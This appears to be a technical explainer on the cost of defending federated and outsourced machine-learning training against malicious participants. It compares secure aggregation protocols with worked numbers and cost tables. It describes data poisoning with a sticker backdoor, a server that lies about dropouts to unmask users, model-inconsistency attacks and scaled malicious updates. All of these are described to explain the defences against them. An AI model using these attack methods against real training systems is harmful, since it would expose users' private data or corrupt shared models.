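# The cost of protecting distributed training against malicious participants, compared with honest-but-curious and trusted settings

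## Who might cheat in distributed training, and how are the costs counted?

In distributed training, several computers, often belonging to different people or organisations, train one machine-learning model together. Phone owners may want a better keyboard without handing over their messages, and hospitals may want a shared diagnostic model without pooling patient records. The participants do not always trust one another or the company coordinating them, so cryptographers have designed protocols that keep the data hidden, and some that also catch participants who break the rules. These protocols add computation, network traffic and storage compared with trusting everyone. Defending against people who actively cheat generally adds more overhead than defending against people who only snoop. How much more depends on what a protocol defends against and what its designers compare it with.

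### One iteration of training

The best-known arrangement is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed for data that people hold on their phones. A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters. In each iteration a central server picks a random fraction of the users and sends them the current parameters. Each chosen user's device improves them by gradient descent on its own data, which means shifting every parameter a little, many times over, in the direction that reduces the model's errors. The device sends back the result, and the server averages what it receives:

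$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the list that user $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of examples that user holds, and $n$ is the total across all participating users. The average becomes the starting point of the next iteration. Users can equally well send only the difference between the new and old parameters, called the update.

The raw data never leave the phone, but the update contains information about them. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user has typed. Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, tested a related leak with 120 simulated vehicles that learn to recognise traffic signs. A classifier used the squared change in each parameter, which one training method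 asks vehicles to share, to predict the most common type of sign in a vehicle's data. It was right 50% to 84% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Federated learning on phones is limited mainly by upload bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, with phones volunteering only while charging on an unmetered connection, for a few iterations a day. One of their test models has 1,663,370 parameters, which at four bytes each makes an upload of 6.7 MB. That takes about seven seconds at 1 MB per second, and the computation on the phone is negligible by comparison. Any protection that doubles the size of the upload would double the upload time.

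In outsourced training, the data owners do no training. Each splits its data into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of a few servers, which train the model on the pieces without ever putting them together. *UTrace* (2024) describes this arrangement of many data owners and few servers as typical for private training. The servers use multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output. Outsourced training does far more work under protection than federated learning, because every multiplication in every layer of the network has to happen on hidden numbers. In federated learning, users train in the clear on their own machines, and only the averaging needs to be hidden. Secure aggregation protocols do this by showing the server the sum of the updates but no single update.

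Some systems mix these arrangements. Yuca and colleagues let users train locally but split each update among three servers instead of sending it to a single averaging server. In *NOMAI* (2026), the computing parties are committees drawn from the users.

### What "malicious" leaves open

In the trusted setting, everyone behaves honestly, and the server sees the data or the updates. An honest-but-curious party (many papers write "semi-honest" or "passive") follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from everything it sees. A malicious, or "active", party may do anything, including sending wrong numbers, not responding, replaying old messages or telling different participants different things.

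*Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, finds that most studies assume honest-but-curious parties because the resulting protocols are faster. This is reasonable for a hospital bound by contract and subject to audit, which may well run the agreed software and still have an employee who reads the logs. The assumption fails when a participant gains from a wrong result, or when an intruder takes over a machine.

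The "malicious" overheads reported in different papers are not always comparable, because the papers differ on who may cheat. In the malicious variant of *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026), the server may cheat, but only after an honest set-up of the users' keys, and misbehaving users are out of scope. Yuca and colleagues also let servers cheat and assume honest users. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) assumes malicious users and two honest-but-curious servers that do not collude. *PRoVeFL* (2026) allows any subset of the users to cheat, together with all servers but one.

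The number of cheating parties matters as much as their roles. Suppose one attacker controls $t$ of $n$ computing parties. There is an honest majority if $t < n/2$ and a dishonest majority if $t \ge n/2$. Protocols for a dishonest majority usually tolerate $t = n-1$, so each participant need trust only itself. With two parties, a single cheat is enough to make a dishonest majority. *MD-ML* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that protocols for a malicious dishonest majority perform one to three orders of magnitude worse than those for weaker threat models. It cites an earlier test in which such a protocol was 277 times slower than an honest-majority one. That test measured inference on an already trained image classifier, MobileNet V1, rather than training.

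Whether most of the servers are honest depends on the organisations that run them, and mathematics cannot guarantee it. If one company rents all three servers, they count as a single party. Yuca and colleagues suggest a carmaker, a supplier and an independent service provider, but whether those three would refuse to collude depends on their contracts and incentives.

The remaining gap concerns the guarantee. Cryptographers define it by a thought experiment. Imagine an incorruptible outsider who collects everyone's inputs, does the computation and hands back the results. A protocol is secure if a cheat can achieve nothing in it that the cheat could not also achieve with the outsider in place. Privacy and correctness both follow. Completion does not always, and *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) sets out the grades by varying what the cheat may ask of the outsider:

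- Under security with abort, the cheat may stop everything, even after seeing the output, and leave the honest parties with nothing.
- Identifiable abort adds a condition: whoever stops the computation exposes at least one corrupt party.
- Fairness allows an abort only before the cheat has learned the output.
- Full security, also called guaranteed output delivery, allows no abort.

Most MPC protocols offer only the first, as De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a comparative study of such protocols, observe. An adversary can then trigger aborts again and again. For a single auction that is a nuisance. Training takes hundreds or thousands of iterations, and a saboteur who aborts each of them prevents any model from appearing, without learning a secret or corrupting a number. The stronger property, robustness, means that the computation yields a correct result although some parties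 cheat. No general protocol can guarantee it against a dishonest majority, which is a proven impossibility and not a shortage of engineering. (Machine-learning papers also use "robustness" for a model's resistance to bad data, a separate matter.)

Protection against malicious participants doesn't always include privacy. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that both the users and the server may be malicious, but it lets the server see every update in plain form. It guarantees that the updates are averaged correctly, which outside auditors can check.

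### A number in three pieces

Secret sharing, which most MPC relies on, illustrates why protecting against active cheating requires extra mechanisms. It splits a value into shares so that enough of them together recover the value, while too few reveal nothing about it. The simplest kind is additive secret sharing.

Suppose a data owner wants to split the number 20 into three shares, one per server, with all arithmetic done modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. The owner draws two random numbers, 37 and 68, and chooses the third share so that all three sum to 20: $20 - 37 - 68 = -85$, which is 15 modulo 100. The servers receive 37, 68 and 15. Any two servers that pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, because the missing share is equally likely to be any of the hundred possible numbers, and each would give a different secret. Real systems use the same method with a larger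 modulus, often $2^{64}$, which matches the 64-bit arithmetic of ordinary processors.

Adding shared numbers takes little computation and no messages between servers. If a second owner splits 30 into the shares 91, 12 and 27, each server adds the two shares it holds, which gives 28, 80 and 42. These add up to 150, or 50 modulo 100, which is the sum of 20 and 30.

If the middle server adds 5 to its share and announces 85 instead of 80, the total becomes 155 and the result 55, which is wrong by exactly 5. Nobody notices, because 85 looks just as random as 80. The server can do this without learning either secret. If the hidden number is a model parameter, the server can shift it by any amount it chooses in every iteration.

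An honest-but-curious protocol needs no defence against a server that alters its share, because it assumes no server will. A protocol secure against malicious servers needs some redundancy to expose the change. When a majority of servers are honest, replication can provide this with little overhead. Each of three servers holds two of the three shares, so if one server alters its copy of a share, it no longer matches the copy on another server. Replication fails against two colluding servers, because together they hold all three shares and can read the secret. Protocols for a dishonest majority instead attach an authentication code to every shared value. The code is a second hidden number that a cheating server cannot adjust to match an altered value, and the servers must carry and check these codes throughout the computation.

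Cheating can break privacy as well as correctness. Some secure aggregation protocols hide each user's input with random masks that cancel in the sum. If the server tells users different things about who has dropped out, it may collect enough information to unmask one user's input.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Protocols that protect against malicious participants often use commitments. A sender commits to a value that it cannot change later, and the receiver learns nothing about the value until the sender reveals it. A common way to do this is to publish a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the value combined with a random string. In the malicious-server variant by Rajabi and Toorani, the server commits this way to the whole list of users' public keys, so it cannot later give different keys to different users.

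The point of a commitment is to fix the order of events, and another check in the same work shows what happens without one. Users multiply the server's sum entry by entry with a public random vector, add up the products and compare the total with one that an independent notary has collected. If the vector is $(2, 3)$ and the true sum is $(5, 4)$, the check value is $2\cdot5 + 3\cdot4 = 22$. The false sum $(8, 2)$ also gives 22, and a server that knows the vector in advance can easily find it. If the server had to commit to its sum before the vector was drawn, a false sum would pass only by luck. Rajabi and Toorani publish the vector first, and accordingly call their check lightweight and not full protection against a malicious server.

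A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A user might prove that every entry of a hidden update lies between −1 and 1. In principle, such proofs can make any honest-but-curious protocol secure against malicious participants. A method from 1987 attaches a proof to each message, showing that the sender computed it as the protocol prescribes. De Viti and colleagues note that this has high overhead, and later researchers have looked for checks with less overhead, such as authentication codes.

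### What a protocol costs

The costs are computation, communication and rounds, and they do not rise and fall together. Users and servers share the computation, and a minute of work on a phone is not equivalent to a minute in a data centre. Communication is the number of bytes sent. A round is an exchange in which someone must wait for a reply, and a single training iteration may need many rounds.

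The number of bytes sent and the number of communication rounds affect running time differently, as two network settings that Zeng and colleagues give as standard for tests show. The local network carries 377 MB per second with a round-trip delay of 0.3 milliseconds, and the wide-area network carries 40 MB per second with a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds. Sending a gigabyte takes under 3 seconds on the local network and 25 seconds on the wide-area network. Ten thousand rounds take 3 seconds on the local network and more than 13 minutes on the wide-area network, even if each message is tiny.

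Many protocols also split their work into a preprocessing phase and an online phase, which begins when the real inputs arrive. Shared numbers are easy to add but hard to multiply, and the standard method of multiplying uses up a triple, which consists of shares of two random numbers and of their product. Triples do not depend on the data, so the parties can make them during preprocessing and keep the online phase short. Protocols that protect against malicious parties must also check the triples, for instance by opening some of them and using the rest. At 64 bits per number, a triple takes 24 bytes at each server, so a billion multiplications with one triple each require 24 GB of storage per server, excluding any authentication codes. A paper that reports only online time may leave out most of the resources a protocol uses.

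Yuca and colleagues give an unusually complete account of such costs. They measured how long three small cloud servers on a fast local network take to average two users' updates to a model with 1.68 million parameters.

| Assumption about the three servers | Who prepares the shares | Total time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious, honest majority | Users | 20.5 s | 27 MB |
| Honest-but-curious, honest majority | Servers | 1,149 s | 108 MB |
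| Malicious, honest majority | Servers | 1,522 s | 399 MB |
| Malicious, dishonest majority | Servers | 6,234 s | 286 GB |

Nearly all of the 286 GB belongs to preprocessing. The online phase sent 242 MB, though it still took almost half of the time.

### Compared with what?

The protocol that protects against one malicious server out of three takes 1.3 times as long as the honest-but-curious protocol in the second row and 74 times as long as the one in the first row. The second-row protocol gets users' data into the computation the same way, so the 1.3 ratio isolates the time added by the checks. The first-row protocol lets users prepare their own shares, a shortcut that Yuca and colleagues built only for honest-but-curious protocols, so 74 is closer to the slowdown someone choosing between the available systems would see. Measured in bytes, the ratios are 3.7 and 15. Neither comparison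 involves the trusted setting, for which Yuca and colleagues report no time.

Overhead factors can be far larger when the baseline is trusted training, because averaging unprotected numbers takes almost no time. In a hypothetical example, a trusted server averages the updates in 0.01 seconds, an honest-but-curious protocol takes 5 seconds, and a protocol secure against malicious participants takes 10. For the averaging step alone, the last protocol takes 2 times as long as the honest-but-curious one and 1,000 times as long as the trusted server. If users also spend 90 seconds per iteration on their own computation, whole iterations take about 90, 95 and 100 seconds, and the factor of 1,000 falls to 1.11.

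Rajabi and Toorani measured something similar when they simulated ten users on one computer with a network of 60,034 parameters. Over 100 iterations, aggregation took 0.19 seconds without protection, 8.7 seconds with protection against an honest-but-curious server and 26.2 seconds with protection against a malicious one. The last figure is 3 times the honest-but-curious one and 137 times the trusted one. The full runs took 6,309, 9,840 and 9,868 seconds, so protecting against a malicious server took 0.3% longer than protecting against an honest-but-curious one and 56% longer than using no protection. The logged cryptographic computation took a few seconds, so most of the extra hour presumably comes from the additional message stages and how the simulation schedules them. Nobody in the experiment cheated or dropped out, so the figures measure the overhead of running the checks. An attack that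 forced a repeat would add more time.

The measured overhead of malicious security also depends on which honest-but-curious protocol is the baseline. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) studies a task other than training, checking a trained network's resistance to small changes in its input while keeping the network hidden. In a general-purpose MPC system, moving from honest-but-curious to malicious security increased the online time from 183 to 586 seconds, a factor of 3.2, and the traffic by a factor of 8.7. A specialised honest-but-curious protocol took only 4.3 seconds, though it relied on a trusted dealer. The maliciously secure run took 136 times as long as that. A specialised protocol with malicious security might close part of the gap, but nobody had built one for this task.

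The factor can even fall below one. De Viti and colleagues timed two protocols for comparing hidden numbers. One assumes honest-but-curious participants and sends a lot of data, while the other protects against malicious participants, assuming an honest majority, and sends little. On a slow link, the malicious-secure protocol was faster. This reflects the protocols' different techniques and the slow network, so it doesn't show that protection against malicious participants adds no overhead.

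### Harmful data in valid form

Even the strongest malicious security does not ensure that a participant's data is correct. A user could photograph stop signs with a small sticker on each, label them all as speed limits, and then train exactly as the protocol prescribes. The update would have the right format, valid signatures and commitments that open correctly, but the averaged model would begin to learn that a stop sign with a sticker means a speed limit. This is an example of poisoning, which means supplying bad data or updates to damage or manipulate the trained model. This form of poisoning is called a backdoor, and it is the most commonly studied form according to *UTrace*.

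This is not a breach under the cryptographic definition, because even the incorruptible outsider in the thought experiment would accept whatever input a party submitted. *Helen* (2019), which presents a system for training linear models when all parties but one may be malicious, notes that the system does not prevent poisoning, because a protocol cannot ensure that a party provides true data. The system does bind each party to one input, so a participant cannot switch datasets partway through or submit another party's input as its own. This prevents some manipulations, but not the one with the stickers.

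A participant can follow the training protocol correctly and still try to spoil the model. The threat model of *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* includes users who follow the protocol to avoid detection while they do this. *SafeNet* (2022), which deals with outsourced training, sets separate limits on the number of corrupt servers and the number of data owners who supply poisoned data. It requires both that the protocol be secure and that the trained model withstand the poisoned data.

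Designers can restrict which inputs participants can use. The parties can require data signed by a trusted source and check the signatures inside the computation, or they can reject any update whose length exceeds a fixed limit, called a norm bound. The norm bound caps how far one user can push the model in one iteration. Input validation is an additional protection with its own overhead, and only some protocols described as secure against malicious participants include it.

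## What does it cost to hide users' updates from the server?

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed the secure aggregation protocol on which many later ones build. They worked at Google and designed it for phones, which have slow uploads and may drop out at any moment. Phones also cannot contact one another directly, so every message between users passes through the same server that should not see their updates. They aimed for a protocol that survives dropouts and at most doubles the traffic of sending updates without protection.

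### Three users and a sum

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5, and the server should learn only the total, 24. All arithmetic is again modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random number, which is 61 for Ana and Ben, 18 for Ana and Chloe, and 45 for Ben and Chloe. One user in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it. Ana sends $7+61+18=86$. Ben sends $12-61+45=-4$, which is 96 modulo 100, and Chloe sends $5-18-45=-58$, which is 42. The server adds 86, 96 and 42 and gets 224, or 24 modulo 100. The random numbers, called pairwise masks, cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Apart from their total, the three messages look random.

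A real update may have a million entries, so each pair of users would need to share a million random numbers. They use key agreement to avoid sending these numbers. Each user publishes a public key and keeps a private one. When Ana combines her private key with Ben's public key, she gets the same short secret that Ben gets from his private key and her public one. The server relays the public keys but cannot compute the secret. Both phones then use the secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches it into as many random-looking numbers as the update has entries.

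Suppose Chloe's phone loses its connection after Ana and Ben have sent their messages. The server holds $86+96$, which is 82 modulo 100, although Ana's and Ben's numbers sum to 19. The excess of 63 is the sum of the masks 18 and 45, which Chloe's message would have cancelled. To prepare for this, each user splits their private key into shares beforehand, one for each user. They use Shamir's secret sharing, which needs only some threshold number $t$ of shares to recover the secret, because the additive sharing described earlier needs all of them. For $t=2$, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. Two points fix the line, while one point leaves every height possible. When Chloe drops out, Ana and Ben send the server their shares of her private key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 18 and 45,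 and subtracts them to get 19.

This recovery can expose a user's number even if nobody cheats. If Chloe's message, 42, is only late and arrives after the server has rebuilt her masks, the server can add 63 back and read her number, 5. Each user therefore adds a second mask, generated from a private seed, and splits that seed into shares too. With second masks of 50, 9 and 33, the three messages become 36, 5 and 75. At the end, the server asks the other users for shares of a user's private key if that user dropped out, or for shares of the second seed if the user's message arrived. An honest user never gives both kinds of share for the same person. If all three finish, the server subtracts the second masks from the total and gets 24. If Chloe's 75 arrives late, removing the pairwise masks leaves 38, which is her number still hidden by the second mask.

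The exchange takes four rounds. Users post their keys, distribute encrypted shares through the server, send their masked updates, and help with unmasking.

### Many users and long updates

For $n$ users with updates of $m$ entries, Bonawitz and colleagues derive the following growth rates. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors.

| | Each user | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $O(n^2+mn)$ | $O(mn^2)$ |
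| Communication | $O(n+m)$ | $O(n^2+mn)$ |
| Storage | $O(n+m)$ | $O(n^2+m)$ |

The $mn$ term in a user's computation comes from expanding one seed per partner into $m$ numbers, and the $n^2$ term comes from computing shares. In practice, masking takes most of the time. In a single-threaded Java prototype with 1,000 users and updates of 100,000 entries, a user needed 1.7 seconds of computation, including 1.4 seconds to prepare the masked update.

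The server's computation grows as $mn^2$ only in the worst case, when many users drop out. With no dropouts, the server removes only each user's second mask, which took 4.9 seconds in the 1,000-user test. If $d$ users drop out after sharing their keys, the server must also rebuild the mask between each of them and each of the $n-d$ survivors. With 100 dropouts among 1,000 users, it had to rebuild $100 \times 900 = 90{,}000$ masks, and the time rose to 181 seconds, or about two milliseconds per mask. With 300 dropouts, it took 414 seconds. The users' computation hardly changed.

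For communication the 2017 work gives an exact factor, comparing what a user exchanges under the protocol with sending the raw update in the trusted setting:

$$\frac{256\,(7n-4) + m\lceil\log_2 R\rceil}{m\lceil\log_2 R_U\rceil}$$

Here $R_U$ is the number of values that one entry can take, and $R = n(R_U-1)+1$ is the number of values that the sum can take. Each user sends or receives $2n$ public keys and $5n-4$ shares, each 256 bits long, which gives the term with $7n-4$. The other term in the numerator is the masked update, which is longer than the raw update because the modulus must be large enough for the sum of all users' entries.

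With 1,024 users and $2^{20}$ entries (1,048,576) of 16 bits each, the raw update is 2.10 MB. Adding up 1,024 entries takes ten more bits, so every masked entry has 26 bits and the masked update is 3.41 MB. Keys and shares add 0.23 MB. The total of 3.64 MB is 1.73 times the raw update, mostly because of the wider entries. Users download most of the keys and shares, so at the 1 MB per second that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones, the upload would take about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.1.

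With 16,384 users, each masked entry needs 30 bits, and the keys and shares grow to 3.67 MB, which is more than the raw update. Together they raise the factor to 3.62. If the update has $2^{24}$ entries, the factor falls to 1.98, because the keys and shares stay the same size. So the overhead in bytes, relative to the update's size, is largest for small models with many users. All these factors are calculated and assume an honest-but-curious server.

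Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the protocol between data centres in different places, where 1,000 users with 100,000 entries each took 23.5 seconds on average. This is far longer than the computation alone because the machines were busy with other work and the time includes network delays and waiting for other participants.

### When the server lies

Because users' messages to each other all pass through the server, a malicious server could pretend to Chloe that it is Ana, Ben and everyone else, and so collect all the shares of her secrets. A public-key infrastructure, an outside register in which every user records a key for verifying signatures, prevents this. Users sign the keys they post, so the server cannot invent users who are not in the register. Without a register, users have to trust the server to pass on the first set of keys honestly, as Rajabi and Toorani do by assuming an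 honest set-up.

The server can also lie about who has dropped out. If $t$ is more than half of $n$, it cannot recover both Chloe's private key and her second seed by asking half the users for shares of one and half for shares of the other, because it needs $t$ shares of each. But each pairwise mask can be recomputed from either partner's private key, and *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this. The server tells users that Chloe's partners have dropped out, collects shares of the partners' keys, and uses those keys to recompute Chloe's pairwise masks. It obtains her second seed through other lies.

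For example, suppose there are 100 users and the threshold is 51. Each user accepts any list with at least 51 survivors, so the server can tell each user that 49 users dropped out, and name a different 49 to different users. This gives the server 4,900 shares of private keys, enough to rebuild 96 keys at 51 shares each. The other four users appear as survivors on every list, so the server also gets their second seeds. It can then compute the sum of those four users' updates, although it should only be able to learn sums of at least 51 updates.

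*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), which describes an early version of the protocol, counters such lies by raising the threshold to two thirds of the users, or four fifths if the server can also read the memory of some of them. In the example, a threshold of 67 would leave the server with a sum of at least 51 updates, but only 33 users could drop out, instead of 49.

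The 2017 version adds a fifth round instead, the consistency check. Once the masked updates are in, each user signs the list of survivors that the server has sent. The server passes the signatures around, and users release their shares only if they see at least $t$ valid signatures on the same list as their own. An honest user signs a single list, while users who collude with the server may sign as many as they like. If $c$ users collude, two different lists can both collect $t$ signatures only if $2t \le n+c$. The protocol is therefore safe when

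$$2t > n + c$$

If the server cheats alone, a threshold just above half the users is enough. If it colludes with up to a third of the users, the threshold must exceed two thirds of them. For 1,000 users this means $t=667$, which tolerates at most 333 colluding users and 333 dropouts, and any sum the server learns includes updates from at least 334 honest users. The guarantee covers only the honest users' privacy, so a cheating user can still distort the sum or make the protocol fail.

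Bonawitz and colleagues timed only the honest-but-curious version, without the register, the signatures and the consistency check. They wrote that including these defences would raise computation and communication only slightly. The arithmetic supports this for communication. Each user receives roughly $2n$ signatures, one set for the posted keys and one for the lists. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, that is 131 KB for 1,024 users, less than 4% of the 3.64 MB above. Running time may increase more, because the defences add a round in which the server must wait again for the slowest phones.

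In their EEG experiments, Rajabi and Toorani measured both versions of a closely related protocol with 40 and 70 users, as well as the ten already described. Besides the commitment to the users' keys, the malicious-server version adds signed statements about whose updates arrived, and signed acknowledgements without which users withhold their shares. The table gives totals over 100 iterations, first for the honest-but-curious version and then for the malicious-server one.

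| Users | Cryptographic computation per user | Traffic, all users | Time in the aggregation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 s → 1.62 s | 248 MB → 257 MB | 8.7 s → 26.2 s |
| 40 | 1.58 s → 2.87 s | 1,005 MB → 1,096 MB | 25.3 s → 48.2 s |
| 70 | 1.95 s → 3.56 s | 1,771 MB → 2,004 MB | 49.5 s → 75.7 s |

Protection against a cheating server multiplied each user's cryptographic computation, which was very small to begin with, by 1.7 to 1.8. Traffic grew by 4% with 10 users and by 13% with 70. The additional traffic is at most a few tens of kilobytes per user per iteration, and it depends on the number of users and partners rather than the size of the model. With a million-parameter network, the increase would be around 1%. Training took less than 1% longer overall at every size.

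The 70-user figures come from a single run. The server's logged computation time at 70 users was lower in the version for the malicious setting, 23 seconds against 40, which Rajabi and Toorani attribute to how the implementation logs time. So differences of ten or twenty seconds in the aggregation column may mean little. The evidence does support calling the increase "slight" for traffic and for the length of a training run on a fast connection.

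### A different model for each user

None of these checks covers the model that the server sends out at the start of an iteration. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can use that model to get around secure aggregation. The server sends Chloe the real model, but sends Ana and Ben parameters chosen so that training on them yields a gradient of zero whatever the data. Ana and Ben follow the protocol but contribute only zeros. The masks still cancel, and the sum that the server receives is Chloe's update alone.

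The attack works just as well with ten thousand users, because every update except Chloe's is still zero. The server can then try to reconstruct Chloe's data by searching for training examples that would produce her gradient, as earlier researchers had done with unprotected updates. A variant is harder to detect because the server tampers with only a few parameters, perhaps two among millions, and the rest of the sum looks ordinary. The server sets those parameters so that their gradient is zero for every other user, and non-zero for Chloe only if her data have some chosen property, such as containing a particular record.

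The cryptography meets its security definition, since the trusted third party in that definition would have returned the same sum. But the definition assumes that honest users choose their own inputs, and in federated learning those inputs depend on what the server sends. A notary like the one Rajabi and Toorani use to check the sum would not detect the problem, because the sum is correct. The other safeguards in their malicious version cover keys and participation, not the model.

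Preventing this attack adds almost no overhead where users share pairwise masks. Ma and colleagues have each user hash the model they receive and mix the hash into the seeds of the pairwise masks. If everyone has the same model, the masks cancel as before. If the models differ, the masks don't cancel and the server gets random numbers. Users send no additional messages, and hashing a few megabytes is quick. The defence ensures only that the models are identical. If the server sends everyone the same rigged model, the masks still cancel, and Chloe's protection is that her update is mixed with other users' real updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists the attack as a threat and recommends verifying that all users hold the same model.

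### Fewer partners and fewer messages

In the 2017 protocol, every user shares a mask with every other user. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a sparse network, in which each user shares masks and secret shares with a small set of neighbours. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of users. In tests by Ma and colleagues, 1,000 users had about 40 neighbours each instead of 999. When a user drops out, the server then has to rebuild about 40 masks rather than 900.

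That saving can exceed the whole overhead of malicious security. Rajabi and Toorani also timed the honest-but-curious version of the dense 2017 design. With 70 users, its aggregation stage took 814 seconds over 100 iterations, while their sparse protocol, which protects against a cheating server, took 76 seconds. Some of the gap must come from the software, because the dense version took eight seconds per iteration for 70 users, while the 2017 Java prototype took two seconds for 500 users with longer updates. With ten users, the dense version was faster, taking 11 seconds against 26.

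Bell and colleagues cover a server that cheats together with a fraction of the users, provided the server behaves while it distributes the keys or a register of keys exists. Ma and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The masks cannot be reused, so users need new keys in every iteration, and the condition must hold each time. The guarantee is also weaker than in the 2017 protocol. With 5,000 users, of whom 20% drop out and another 20% cheat, a malicious server may learn separate sums for two groups of users instead of one sum for all.

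The malicious version also needs six exchanges between server and users per iteration, and these are slow because of the waiting. Flamingo, the system built by Ma and colleagues, needs three. Most users send only one message, which contains the masked update and encrypted copies of their seeds. A small committee of users, 60 in most of the tests, jointly holds the decryption key. Its members sign and compare the list of survivors, then help the server recover the seeds it needs. This is the same consistency check as before, but only the committee runs it. The users' long-term keys stay secret, so they can be reused throughout training. Flamingo withstands a server that cheats throughout, together with a bounded fraction of the users. Within the committee, the cheating fraction plus twice the dropout rate must stay below one third.

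Ma and colleagues simulated training with 128 users per iteration, realistic network delays and 1% dropouts. Their baseline was trusted federated learning, in which the server can see the users' updates.

| Task | Entries per update | Flamingo, compared with trusted training | Bell and colleagues' protocol, compared with Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 8,000 | 1.4 times as long | 5.5 times as long |
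| Small colour photographs | 500,000 | 1.7 times as long | 4.8 times as long |

Multiplying the two factors puts the protocol of Bell and colleagues at about eight times the trusted running time in both tasks, even though Ma and colleagues had relaxed one of its security requirements to speed it up. It is slower than Flamingo because the simulated server waits for replies for a fixed period of up to ten seconds in every step, and the older protocol has six waits to Flamingo's three. Flamingo needs more computation. In a separate test with 1,000 users, a Flamingo user took 0.22 seconds to prepare an update and a user of the older protocol 0.02, and Flamingo's server also worked longer. The consistency check of 2017 also adds a wait by turning four rounds into five, so it could lengthen an aggregation by about a quarter on a slow network.

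In LERNA, designed by Li, Lin and colleagues, users share secrets once and reuse that set-up, which saves a round in every later aggregation. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) reports that this sharing takes 2 GB of communication per user. Flamingo avoids sending that much data but requires a fixed set of users, all with registered keys, before training begins.

Willow removes that requirement, and users no longer have to wait for one another. If ten suitable phones become available each second, gathering 10,000 takes about 17 minutes, and the first may be gone by then. A Willow user can send a single message at any time and leave. The message contains the update, encrypted under a fresh short key, and the key itself, encrypted for a committee. Adding two encrypted updates gives an encryption of their sum under the sum of their keys. The server adds everything up, and the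 committee decrypts only the sum of the keys. The committee's work does not grow with the size of the model.

Bell-Clark and colleagues describe one variant for an honest-but-curious server and another for a malicious one. The second adds verifiers because a malicious server could ask the committee to decrypt a single user's key instead of the sum. The verifiers check a public record to confirm that the encrypted total contains each contribution once. Their combined work grows in proportion to the number of users, but many verifiers can divide it among themselves. A less demanding form of the check catches a cheating server only with some fixed probability, for example 90%, which may be enough for a company with a reputation to lose. Only committee members and verifiers need registered keys, and most of each group must be honest.

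Both variants assume that some users may cheat, which can do damage even when the server is honest-but-curious. An attacker who controls one user and sees what the server receives could submit the negated sum of the encrypted keys received so far. The next user's key would then be the only one left in the total. To prevent this, each user attaches a zero-knowledge proof that they know the key they encrypted.

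For updates of 100,000 entries, a Willow user uploads less than 500 KB and the server spends 407 milliseconds of computation per user. That is almost seven minutes for 1,000 users, although many machines can share the work. Willow uses more server computation than the 2017 prototype to save users' time. For the same numbers of users and entries, the prototype needed five seconds without dropouts and three minutes with 10% dropouts.

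Willow also lacks the register of users that older protocols rely on to stop a malicious server from inventing users. The server can group one real user with invented ones, subtract the invented updates from the sum and read the real user's update. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding random noise to limit what such a sum reveals. The defence against inconsistent models also has to change, because Willow has no pairwise masks into which users could mix a hash.

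*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) uses the same one-message idea and claims security with abort against malicious adversaries. It reports less than one second of server computation, even as the number of users grew, and less user computation than Flamingo or the 2017 and 2020 protocols. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, presented in May 2026) objects that OPA requires substantial cryptographic computation from both server and users. The two assessments come from competing teams, and *DisAgg* is designed for an honest-but-curious server.

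Karthikeyan's team at the bank JPMorgan has since contributed a one-shot protocol to Flower, a widely used open-source framework for federated learning. Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot* describes the same ingredients as OPA, including a pseudorandom generator whose outputs add up when the seeds do, so a committee only has to supply the sum of the seeds. Every user and committee member sends one message per aggregation, and dropouts do not stop it. The published test involved ten users and credit card fraud data. Flower does not state whether the module protects users from a cheating server or give figures for its overhead.

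## What does it cost to check an update that stays hidden?

Masks hide harmful updates as well as honest ones. Suppose a server averages the updates of 1,000 users, and one user wants to shift the model by a vector $v$. That user submits $1000v$. Averaging divides it by 1,000, so the model moves by $v$ plus the change the honest users would have caused. A server that could read individual updates would notice one a thousand times longer than the rest and reject it. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so it cannot tell which user sent the harmful update.

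The standard countermeasure is a norm bound, which limits the size of each user's update. The vector $(3,4)$ has an L2 norm, or length, of 5 and an L-infinity norm, or largest absolute entry, of 4. If every user must keep the L2 norm below a limit $B$, one user among 1,000 can move the average by at most $B/1000$. The server cannot measure a hidden update, so each user must prove in zero knowledge that theirs respects the limit.

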